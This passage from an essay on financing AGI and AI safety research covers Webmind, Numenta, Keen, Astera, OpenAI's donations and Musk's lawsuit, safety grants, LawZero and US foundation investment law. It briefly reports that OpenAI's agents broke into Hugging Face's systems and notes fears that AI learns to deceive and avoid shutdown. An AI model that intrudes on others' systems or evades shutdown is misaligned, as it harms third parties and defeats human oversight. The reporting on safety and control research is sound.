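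In 1999 Andy Siciliano, who had made a fortune trading derivatives and was bored with retirement, became chief executive of Webmind and invested a substantial sum. He and his friends paid most of the bills from then on, and at one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. Webmind had hoped to support itself by selling simpler products while it finished its thinking machine. But hardly anyone believed that its program for predicting financial markets worked, and its software for sorting documents found only a few customers. At the start of 2001 the team got all the parts of its AI Engine running together for the first time, but the system was hundreds of times too slow to teach.

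By then the internet bubble had burst. An overseas media company that had promised to invest pulled out after eight months of negotiation. Siciliano's circle agreed to put in more, but a large part of that money disappeared when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. Other possible rescuers had become sceptical or had financial troubles of their own.

Neither individual backers nor venture firms have a duty to invest again, but a venture fund that raised its money before a crash can keep investing through it if its managers want to. Webmind's backers were losing money in the same crash that stopped its customers from buying, so the company lost investment and sales at the same time.

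Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and his team's failure to turn enough of its research into products. He also wished he had raised enough money for five years at the start, as companies designing new chips sometimes do, and thought he could have done so in 1998 if he had known more about business. That would have carried Webmind past the crash. It is much less certain that five years would have been enough to finish the AI Engine, although Webmind still planned to complete it in mid-2002 when it announced its likely bankruptcy.

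### Contract work and the budget of 2010

By June 2001 Goertzel was looking for investors again. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) describes a start-up with about a dozen former Webmind staff. The company planned to use AI techniques in software that analyses gene and protein data, and hoped to dominate the market for such software.

Goertzel's next company, Novamente, supported itself with similar contract work. Rogers had advised researchers to make their money first, but Novamente earned it while doing the research. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that he and his colleagues had written perhaps 40 per cent of the system he wanted, which he now called CogPrime. Apart from the core, they had largely chosen the parts that Novamente's projects needed, which were often not the best base for AGI. He did not expect the unfinished system to show 40 per cent of the intended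 abilities, because the parts had to work together. The contracts had therefore funded a good deal of software, but that software provided little evidence that the design was right.

That year he published a budget for a properly staffed project to build an "AGI toddler", a system that could learn and that people could teach. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people to make the software run across many computers, five for robotics and five to build a virtual world. Five support staff, a business manager, Goertzel and his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin brought the total to 33. At 130,000 dollars each, including overheads, they would cost 4.3 million dollars a year, which he rounded up to 5 million to cover computers and an office. Over five years that came to 25 million dollars, or as little as 10 million if he hired mostly in cheaper countries. He thought it might take three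 to eight years to build the system.

Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could have paid the whole sum. Many respected the project and, he believed, would have funded it if they had been confident enough that it would work. But when they asked an AI expert at the local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Ray Kurzweil, a famous optimist, predicted it for 2029, which gave an investor in 2010 no reason to hurry. Goertzel and his co-authors had just written a 900-page book about the design, but no investor was likely to read it, and his conference papers were too short for anyone to judge the design by them.

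Goertzel concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration startling enough to make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight. But he recognised that he needed the money to build it first. One reader was glad he didn't have the money, because nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe. Goertzel answered that people would learn more about safety by building and testing systems than by theorising.

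The wealthy people who held back had better reasons than Goertzel allowed. In 2001 he said the thinking machine was three-quarters finished, and nine years later he said its successor was 40 per cent finished. The design had changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but even a rich person who couldn't assess the design could see that the machine was still unfinished after nine years. Wealthy people are free to accept poor odds, but that doesn't help them if they can't tell whether the odds are one in ten or one in ten thousand. A venture investor would have looked for a cheap first experiment. Goertzel promised dramatic progress that anyone could see within three to five years, so at his American prices the first test of his claims would have cost 15 to 25 million dollars.

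### Hawkins, Carmack and McCaleb

A rich founder can start without convincing anyone else. Jeff Hawkins made his money from the Palm and Handspring handheld computers, but his main interest was how the brain's cortex works, and in 2002 he set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute to study it. Hawkins (2002), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, told a Stanford audience that starting a non-profit was just like starting a business, except that "I'm paying for the whole thing". He directed the institute until 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jeff Hawkins*, and it is now part of the University of California, Berkeley.

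Hawkins then founded a company, Numenta, with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm and Handspring, and a doctoral student named Dileep George. Dubinsky warned in Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* that a commercial product might be several years away. Nineteen years after its founding, Numenta was earning revenue by selling machine-learning services to businesses alongside Intel and other partners. Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reports that the foundation gave Numenta $2.7 million to build software based on Hawkins's theory of the brain.

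Numenta published that software for anyone to use in November 2024, as a framework for systems that learn by sensing and moving. Two months later it announced that the work would move to a separate non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, with seven full-time staff. Hawkins sits on both boards. The Thousand Brains Project welcomed the chance to work without "the distractions of for-profit motivations". Hawkins had begun the research in a non-profit in 2002, and a company that also had customers to serve kept it going for two decades before it returned to one.

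In August 2022 Carmack raised 20 million dollars for Keen from Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and other rich technologists, along with the venture firms Sequoia and Capital Factory. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* quotes his explanation that he could fund the company himself but would work with more discipline if other people's money was at risk. A real drawback of paying for one's own research is that nobody else is in a position to stop it.

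The 20 million was supposed to last about ten years. Carmack thought AGI still needed around half a dozen new ideas, and he wanted to look for them in small experiments before spending 100 million on computers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, became his partner in September 2023, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). The team has six people, according to the blog post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*.

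Keen's researchers have returned to the Atari games DeepMind became known for, using a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. The game keeps running while the program decides what to do, whereas in the usual computer tests it waits. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, report a delay of about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing and the joystick moving, not counting the time the program takes to choose. Their learning program still improved at six games over about 145 hours of play without human help, but what it had learned could work much worse after small changes in the conditions. The equipment costs less than 1,000 dollars to build. This is careful work on a narrow problem, and after nearly four years it does little to settle whether Carmack's larger bet is right.

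Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency businesses Ripple and Stellar, set up the non-profit Astera Institute in 2020. Its AGI programme, Obelisk, has looked to natural intelligence for ideas that today's AI lacks. Astera (2025) promised more than 600 million dollars over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. Two months later McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, committed more than 1 billion dollars over the coming decade to AGI research. He argues that commercial investors have crowded into one approach, training ever larger transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots) on ever more data, and that brain-like systems might be easier to align with human thinking. The claim about alignment is only a hypothesis, but because McCaleb is spending his own money,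 he didn't have to convince anyone else of it.

Dileep George, the new head of the work, helped to found Numenta, then worked at Vicarious, which had venture and philanthropic money, and at Google DeepMind. Founders, investors, a large company and now a patron have paid him in turn to pursue AI modelled on the brain. Astera's researchers plan to record the brain activity of mice performing tasks, then look for designs that could work in software, according to ChainCatcher's *Ripple and Stellar founder Jed McCaleb plans to invest $1 billion* (2026).

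McCaleb has also bought shares. He made the largest investment in a 20 million dollar round for the start-up Generally Intelligent. A year later, Astera led a 200 million dollar round that valued the company, by then renamed Imbue, at more than 1 billion dollars, according to Threshold's *AI Research Lab Imbue Nabs $200 Million To Build AI 'Agents'*.

A patron can easily change what he funds. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) explain that after five years of trying different approaches, they would concentrate on intelligence and the life sciences, partly because they know those fields best. They gave the leaders of each division wide authority and promised them long-term funding. Researchers in other fields are now less likely to get funding from Astera, however good their work is.

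### How long a fortune lasts

Suppose a patron spends b dollars in the first year and multiplies the spending by g every year after that. The total after n years is b + bg + bg² and so on, up to bg^(n−1). Multiplying this sum by g and subtracting the original cancels everything except bg^n − b, so a fortune F lasts until

b(g^n − 1)/(g − 1) = F.

If spending stays flat, g is 1 and the fortune lasts F/b years. A fortune of 1 billion dollars, with 50 million spent in the first year, would last 20 years. If spending doubles every year, the same fortune lasts about 4.4 years, because the patron will have spent 750 million after four years and the fifth year would cost another 800 million.

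If the unspent money earns 5 per cent a year, the same formula works with g/1.05 in place of g.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years until 1 billion dollars runs out | With a 5% return on unspent money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 62 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Good investment returns triple how long the fortune lasts if spending stays flat, but they make little difference if spending doubles every year, because most of the money is spent before it can earn much. A larger fortune doesn't help much either. ChainCatcher, citing Forbes, puts McCaleb's wealth at about 3.9 billion dollars. If he spent 50 million dollars in the first year and doubled his spending every year, all of it would last 6.3 years, less than two years longer than one billion would. Much of that wealth comes from cryptocurrency, so it could also shrink before he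 spends it.

Astera's billion for AGI averages 100 million a year over ten years. If the budget grew by 25 per cent a year, Astera would have to start with about 30 million for the money to last the decade, and would spend 224 million in the final year. If the budget doubled every year, Astera could spend no more than about 1 million in the first year.

Keen's $20 million lasts ten years at a steady $2 million a year, as Carmack intended. If he started at $2 million and doubled the spending every year, the money would run out in about three and a half years. He can afford to wait for his half-dozen ideas as long as he can test them cheaply. If one of them works only on a very large computer, he will need a much richer backer to test it.

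## Donations and public grants for AI laboratories

A laboratory that needs more money than one person has can ask other donors, or a government, for money it will never have to repay. The hurdle formula does not apply to a gift, because the donor will not get the money back even if the project succeeds. Someone who gives 1 million dollars to a project with a 10 per cent chance of success only has to believe that success would do at least 10 million dollars' worth of good. That good can go to people who never pay the laboratory anything, so a donor can fund work that no shareholder would want.

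### What a donor can ask for

American tax law encourages charitable gifts. Donors can deduct them from their taxable income, and private foundations must give a minimum amount to charity every year, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a court motion against one of its early donors. In exchange, donors give up ownership of the money.

A donor may let a charity spend a gift on anything within its mission, or may restrict the gift to a purpose such as a particular line of research. One donor funded a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA to support basic science, on condition that the money would go to another Californian medical school if UCLA broke the terms. UCLA accepted the gift but did not hire a qualified person, and a Californian court let the donor sue. The case appears in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne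 Gonzalez Rogers.

American charities report to their donors and also file a public tax return each year showing their income and spending. Large donors often pay in instalments, which lets them stop if the results disappoint them. Venture funds stage their payments in much the same way, but a donor, unlike a venture fund, usually has no vote on who runs the laboratory.

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit funded by donations, ran on a few hundred thousand dollars a year in the later 2000s. At the 130,000 dollars per person that Ben Goertzel budgeted in 2010, 400,000 dollars would pay for about three people, compared with the 33 he wanted for his "AGI toddler". Three people could write theoretical papers and warn others about a danger, as the institute did, but they could not have built a large AI system to test their ideas on.

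### OpenAI as a donor-funded laboratory

OpenAI tried to fund a far larger laboratory with donations. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it as a non-profit in December 2015 because they thought someone other than Google should develop AGI. They promised that the technology would benefit the public and announced that donors had committed $1 billion.

OpenAI received much less in donations than the billion dollars announced. In a court motion, it cited tax filings showing donations of about 133.2 million dollars between 2016 and 2020, or 13 per cent of the announced sum. This does not prove that the donors broke their word, since the founders said at the start that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the first few years, and from 2019 OpenAI could raise money from investors instead. But a laboratory cannot use commitments to pay salaries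 until the money arrives, and the announcement did not tell outsiders how much each donor had promised or when it was due.

Musk gave OpenAI about 38 million dollars, according to the court order on FindLaw. He gave about 25 million in quarterly payments of 5 million between 2016 and 2017, and the other 12.7 million covered the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Fortune (2025) put his total at around 45 million. If the 133.2 million donated to OpenAI includes everything he paid, he supplied about 29 per cent of it. Another donor's 2017 grant came with a seat on the board. In 2016 Microsoft sold OpenAI computing at a discount in return for being named as a sponsor.

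OpenAI spent about 51 million dollars in 2018. It received an average of less than 27 million a year in donations from 2016 to 2020, so those five years of donations would have covered about two years and seven months of spending at the 2018 rate. Even 51 million was not much for a laboratory with OpenAI's ambitions. DeepMind was spending 260 million a year on staff alone soon after Google bought it.

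By then OpenAI had also lost much of its income from Musk. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to set up a for-profit company, he told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk stopped his quarterly payments but kept paying for the offices. Another year of payments, at $5 million a quarter, would have covered about two-fifths of OpenAI's spending in 2018.

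DeepMind had a similar setback when Founders Fund withdrew 10 million dollars from its funding round. Hassabis could offer shares to another investor, whereas OpenAI had no shares to sell until it set up a company.

### Why OpenAI gave up on donations

In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers explained the change to California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. A group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations had asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The lawyers wanted to persuade him that the assets were safe, so their claims about cost need checking.

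According to the letter, the founders first believed that donations would be enough, but early research taught them that progress depended mainly on computing power. OpenAI's need for it grew exponentially. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI also had to pay enough to keep its engineers while for-profit rivals spent billions on the same research. By 2018, the board had concluded that a laboratory relying on donations would fall behind.

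Whether donors could pay for GPT-3 depends on the starting cost as well as the 17,000-fold increase. If the computing for one model cost 1,000 dollars, a 17,000-fold increase would bring the bill to 17 million dollars, which a few rich people could pay. The trend is a better argument that donations would not be enough, because a second increase of the same size would bring the bill to 289 billion dollars, which no group of donors could pay.

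The lawyers also claimed that developing GPT-3 cost billions of dollars, which is hard to believe unless OpenAI's first round from other investors was enormous. Besides that round, OpenAI had received 133 million dollars in donations and a promise of 1 billion from Microsoft by the end of 2020. Microsoft's next 2 billion came in March 2021, after GPT-3 was finished.

The founders' messages from 2017 are better evidence because they long predate any lawsuit. In them, the founders worried that AGI would "ultimately require large amounts of capital", more than they could collect in donations. Some of them also had other reasons to want a company. Brockman asked in his private notes what would take him to 1 billion dollars, and later wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". Even if he wanted to be rich, he may have been right about the cost of computing.

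OpenAI's founders still had donors they could ask. In November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk their ideas for raising more donations, and Brockman noted that they wanted to get more results first. This was sensible, because a striking result attracts donors as well as investors. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest 1 billion dollars in it, more than seven times what donors gave OpenAI in five years.

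Whether OpenAI needed the investors depends on what one thinks its purpose was. Its charter says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society. A laboratory that accepts this has to keep up with its richest competitors, however much they spend. In their letter, OpenAI's lawyers cited Google's plan to spend 75 billion dollars in 2025. Jed McCaleb's funding for AGI research, unusually generous at about 100 million dollars a year, would cover half a day of that spending. A laboratory that wanted to study AI without being at the cutting edge would not have to match those budgets.

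### Musk v. OpenAI and what a donor can enforce

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning money that the recipient must hold and use for a stated charitable purpose. He claimed that OpenAI had broken this trust by becoming in effect a closed, for-profit business. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a non-profit and share its technology freely as open source.

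The case depended partly on the difference between general and restricted gifts. Under the rules Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied, money given to a charity creates a trust if it is given for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is given for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026). They also pointed out that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts.

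Musk did not donate to OpenAI directly. His first donations went through YC.org, a charity that received money on OpenAI's behalf until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He then used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Someone who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can later advise the fund which charities to support, but the fund owns the money and may ignore the advice. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had therefore given up any right to complain about what happened to the money.

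The judge rejected that argument in her January 2026 ruling. The funds had paid OpenAI on Musk's advice, and she thought that shutting out donors who give this way would greatly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. She sent the question of his conditions to trial because there was enough evidence on both sides. In March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

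Brockman's notes helped Musk's case because he wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk about the non-profit, that if they turned OpenAI into a company three months later "then it was a lie". When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business.

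Other evidence helped OpenAI. Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the new subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

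On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). He had three years to sue (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the time had run out because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit began in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust.

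Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Because other parts of the lawsuit were still open, he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of about 10 August 2026, she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge had also ordered the two sides into mediation, so they could still settle. The appeal in the headline of International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

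If Musk appeals, he may find it hard to win. Goldman quotes the judge as saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding about the dates, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

The time limit is awkward for donors because a charity can change gradually. At the first sign of trouble, a donor may have little evidence to show a court, and may run out of time to sue while waiting for proof. Small donors could not pay for a case like Musk's anyway, so they depend on the state attorney general, who can enforce charitable trusts for the public but may decide not to. According to OpenAI's letter, the California attorney general's office turned down Musk's own request to sue on its behalf.

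Donors have better protection if they settle the terms before paying. A written agreement could require the laboratory to remain a non-profit, report any planned change, and send unspent money to another charity if it breaks the terms, as the UCLA donor's agreement did. Paying in instalments also helps, since a donor can withhold the next one without going to court. None of this would give the donor a share of the laboratory's success. Musk's expert witness attributed 134 billion dollars of OpenAI's value to Musk's 38 million dollars in donations, about 3,500 times as much, but Musk was asking for the damages to go to charity.

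### How much money there is for safety research

Philanthropic spending on AI safety research was probably a little more than $100 million in 2024. This figure is rough because people disagree about which research counts as safety, and AI companies do not usually publish what they spend on it themselves. Multi-year grants also make the total uncertain. A three-year grant of $36 million can appear as $36 million in the year the donor approves it or as $12 million each year, which is a large difference when the whole field receives so little.

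Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplied about half of the 2024 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple also founded Good Ventures, an early backer of Vicarious. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's grants include 36 million dollars for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026.

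Grants are well suited to this kind of investigation because its findings can be useful to every AI company and to the public but would be hard to sell. An investigator that needed OpenAI as a customer would also have a reason to be lenient with it. Redwood's main funder does not need OpenAI to look good in order to get its money back. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects new AI fortunes to increase American philanthropy greatly, though that depends on what AI shares turn out to be worth.

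Governments have started to pay as well. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in 2025 with about 15 million pounds from governments, companies and philanthropies, and had about 27 million by early 2026. Grants can be up to 1 million pounds, enough for a small university team, and some recipients also get computing time. Some of the money comes from AI companies, whose products the researchers may need to criticise. A public body chooses the projects, which reduces that conflict of interest, but the companies can still stop contributing.

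### A few donors and short grants

If one donor supplies half of a field's money and leaves, the others have to double their giving to keep spending level. Even while the money keeps coming, a large donor's opinions count for too much. Anthropic could find investors despite its early rejections because there are hundreds of venture firms and many rich people who buy shares. A safety researcher whose plan does not appeal to Coefficient Giving has far fewer other funders to ask. Some researchers will therefore propose what they think the main donor wants.

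A wealthy donor can pay several independent people to choose grants, so that a researcher whom one of them misjudges may still get funding from another. But all of the grants still depend on the same fortune.

Many research grants last only one to three years. A new laboratory with two years of funding might spend the first six months hiring, then have to apply for its next grant six months before the money runs out. That leaves one year of full work to show the donor, which may be enough for a series of small experiments but doesn't suit research that might take five years to produce a clear result. Good people may also turn down a job that could end in two years if an AI company offers them a permanent one.

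Short grants protect the donor. Goertzel wanted five years of money for Webmind, and a donor who agreed might have paid for five years of work on a design that was hundreds of times too slow. A long grant with an outside review in the middle would be a reasonable compromise. The reviewers would have to judge whether the research was done well, since a competent team can spend two years finding out that an idea does not work.

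The most obvious weakness of gifts is their size. OpenAI received 133 million dollars in gifts over five years, less than 2 per cent of the 7 billion that Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised in two. OpenAI's lawyers were right that donors cannot pay for a laboratory that trains the most capable models of its time, although their figure for GPT-3 is doubtful.

Much safety research does not need that much money. Researchers can test a model that a company has already trained, look for hidden faults in a small one, or work out on paper what a safety method would have to guarantee. If a researcher costs 300,000 dollars a year with overheads, Redwood's 36 million dollars would pay for a team of ten for twelve years, though it would make no noticeable difference to a company like Google.

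This reply is convincing for research on existing systems if researchers have access to them. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI asked it to. A company can refuse other investigators, and donations cannot secure access if it does. Small models are an imperfect substitute because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the largest ones.

### LawZero and public money

LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, does safety research that needs a great deal of computing. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched it in June 2025. He feared that the most advanced AI systems were learning to deceive people and avoid being shut down. Its researchers are building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm.

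LawZero started with about 30 million US dollars from private donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In September 2026 it announced 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit. That is somewhat more than 200 million US dollars, and more than OpenAI received from all its donors in its first five years. The private money let LawZero hire a team before it asked the governments for more. Early donors can help in this way even when they could never fund the whole project.

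LawZero will use the public money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". Governments usually want something for their country in return for a grant, even if they do not ask for shares. Buying computing in Canada may suit LawZero, but it might have found the same computing more cheaply elsewhere.

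LawZero has said it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. It has no shareholders, but it now depends on two governments for most of its money, and a new government in either country could have different priorities. Having two government funders gives it some protection, since one might continue if the other withdrew.

The larger uncertainty is how much computing power Scientist AI will need. If a fairly small system can reliably monitor a much more capable agent, the grant could last LawZero for years. If the monitor has to be nearly as capable as the agent, its cost will rise with that of the most advanced models, and LawZero will have the same problem that worried OpenAI's founders in 2017.

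## When a charity may buy shares in an AI company

A charity that buys shares in a company might get its money back and could spend any profit on more grants, whereas LawZero's donors will get none of their money back, however well its research goes. In the United States, the rules on such purchases are strictest for private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company and give it away as grants.

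### Three routes under US law

A foundation keeps most of its money in an endowment, a pool of investments that pays for its grants. Its managers can buy shares in an AI company for the endowment purely for profit, as long as they use ordinary business care and prudence. If they don't, the investment counts as endangering the foundation's charitable purpose, and the foundation owes a tax of 10 per cent of the amount invested, according to *IRC Section 4944(c)*, a guide from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. A careless purchase of 5 million dollars in shares would cost at least 500,000 dollars in tax, on top of any loss on the shares.

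Prudent managers can still buy shares in a risky start-up. The IRS considers each investment as part of the foundation's whole portfolio and judges the decision by what the managers knew at the time. Losing 5 million dollars on a failed laboratory would barely affect a foundation with 1 billion dollars, but the managers of a foundation with 10 million dollars would find the same purchase very hard to defend.

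Managers can also choose endowment investments partly to help the foundation's cause. Foundations call these mission-related investments, although the tax code doesn't define the term. An IRS notice, reprinted in full in Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Guidance on Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015), confirmed that managers may accept a lower expected return from an investment that furthers the foundation's charitable purposes, as long as they are prudent. Klavens Law Group's *Mission Related Investing* (2018) says the notice removed a mismatch between federal tax law and the state laws on how charities invest.

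A program-related investment is closer to a grant. The foundation makes it for a charitable purpose, profit is not a significant aim, and the usual standard of prudence doesn't apply. It also counts toward the amount the foundation has to pay out each year, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin. That amount is generally about 5 per cent of the foundation's assets, according to Grantable's *Aphorism Foundation*. A foundation with 1 billion dollars must pay out about 50 million a year. If it makes a program-related investment of 10 million, it needs to give only about 40 million in grants. If the company later returns the 10 million, the foundation has to add that sum to its required payout for that year.

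| | Endowment investment for profit | Mission-related investment | Program-related investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for buying | Profit | Profit and the mission | The mission |
| Usual standard of prudence applies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts toward the yearly payout | No | No | Yes |
| Counts toward the limit on owning one business | Yes | Yes | No |

Program-related investments come out of the same budget as grants, so a foundation should compare them with the grants it could make instead. The money is also limited. The Kresge Foundation's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) list about 97 million dollars in program-related investments and 4.1 billion in other investments at the end of 2025. A company that qualifies only as an ordinary investment can seek money from the much larger pool, but it has to compete with everything else the endowment could buy.

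### The tests for a program-related investment

The investment's primary purpose must be charitable, which in tax law includes scientific and educational purposes. The investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation must be making it for that reason. Research on making AI safe could meet this standard as science in the public interest. But a foundation must also follow its own founding documents, so one that exists only to support the arts probably couldn't invest in AI safety.

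Buying shares doesn't count as a program-related investment just because the foundation spends the profits on charity. The regulations, reproduced in Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, give the example of a foundation that buys 100,000 dollars' worth of a company's shares and uses the dividends for its charitable work. The purchase doesn't qualify because owning the shares does not itself further the charitable purpose. A foundation that bought shares in a chip company to raise money for safety grants would fail to qualify for the same reason.

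Earning income or making a gain on the shares must also not be a significant purpose of the foundation's investment. To judge this, the IRS considers whether people who invest only for profit would be likely to invest on the same terms. If they would, the foundation will have trouble showing that profit was not a significant purpose, though this evidence alone doesn't settle the matter.

A later profit does not by itself disqualify the investment. In another example from the regulations, a foundation buys shares in a small business in a run-down part of a city because the business needs more equity before lenders will offer it reasonable interest rates. The purchase qualifies even if the shares rise in value. The rule is sensible because otherwise a foundation could safely invest only in companies it expected to do badly.

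Finally, the foundation can't use the investment to influence legislation or take part in an election campaign. It would fail this test if it bought shares in an AI laboratory so that the laboratory would lobby for a safety law. The rule makes an exception for a company that talks to lawmakers about a bill directly affecting it, but only if the cost is tax-deductible. Congress ended most deductions for lobbying in 1993, so the exception may now cover very little. Adler & Colvin suggest getting a written promise that the company will not use the money for politics, though they say such a promise is harder to find in a share purchase than in a loan.

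### The vaccine company

The government added nine examples to the regulations in 2016, because the original ten, from 1972, were mostly about poverty and run-down cities. In the new example closest to technical research (Federal Register, 2016), a drug company's research shows that a vaccine could be developed within ten years against a disease that mostly affects poor people in developing countries. Neither the company nor its competitors will do the work, because the likely return is much lower than they require.

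A foundation offers to invest, and the company sets up a subsidiary to develop the vaccine. The foundation buys ordinary shares in the subsidiary, so its money funds the vaccine and not the company's other drugs. It expects a lower return than the market would normally offer for the same risk.

In exchange, the subsidiary agrees to sell the vaccine to poor people in developing countries at a price they can afford, though it may charge everyone else the market price. It also agrees to publish substantially all results useful to the public, as soon as it reasonably can without losing the chance to patent them. The foundation therefore gets a public benefit that it can specify in a contract, as well as shares that might become valuable.

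The charity may make this investment because its primary purpose is to fund scientific research in the public interest, and because investors looking for profit have already turned the project down. The ten-year wait for a return is one reason they might do so. Even if success were certain, a fund that requires 25 per cent a year would need about nine times its money back after ten years, while a foundation that accepts 3 per cent would need only about 1.3 times.

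One commenter on the draft regulations asked the government to drop the promise to publish from the example, arguing that affordable vaccines were charitable enough. The government kept it because the example came from a real ruling, but said that other arrangements could also qualify. An AI safety company would therefore not have to copy every term, though it would still need to explain how the public would benefit.

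The next example in the regulations covers a company that has found some investors but not enough. A recycling business in a developing country has raised money from a few commercial investors who care about the environment, but everyone else has refused because the expected return is too low. If a foundation buys shares on the same terms as those few investors, the purchase also qualifies, even though the shares could pay very well if the business succeeds.

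### A sought-after laboratory and a company nobody wants

The Council on Foundations' *Examples of Permissible and Impermissible Program-Related Investments* lists the 19 examples, which include a coffee buyer and a child care centre but no software company. The two cases below are invented, and the conclusions are analysis of how the tests would probably apply, not an IRS ruling.

Suppose a frontier lab wants to raise $10 billion and investors have offered $30 billion. A foundation that cares about safety gets permission to buy $20 million of shares at the same price and on the same terms as the other investors. It hopes that having a shareholder with its values will make the lab more careful.

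The foundation's motive may be sincere, but the purchase would be hard to justify as a program-related investment. Investors who seek only profit have already offered the laboratory three times as much money as it wants on the same terms. The foundation would also struggle to show that its purchase significantly furthers safety, because without it the laboratory would sell the same shares to somebody else and do the same research. It might help a little if the laboratory were a public benefit corporation, because the foundation could point to a stated public purpose, but according to the Federal Register notice, that status does not determine whether an investment qualifies.

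The foundation could still buy the shares with its endowment, as an ordinary or a mission-related investment. The purchase would then need to be prudent, which is a much easier standard to meet for a large foundation buying a small stake.

The foundation could also ask the laboratory to set up a subsidiary to do safety research it would not otherwise pay for, and to promise to publish the results. That deal would be much more like the vaccine company example. The laboratory's wealth would not rule it out, because one of the 1972 examples allows a cheap loan to a large, financially secure company to persuade it to build a factory in a poor area. But the foundation would need good evidence that the laboratory would not have done the research anyway.

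Suppose a start-up makes tools that test AI models for hidden dangerous behaviour. It has few likely customers, and thirty venture firms have refused to invest. A foundation pays 2 million dollars for 25 per cent of the company. In exchange, the company agrees to publish its testing methods and let university researchers use the tools for free. If it abandons safety work, it must buy back the foundation's shares.

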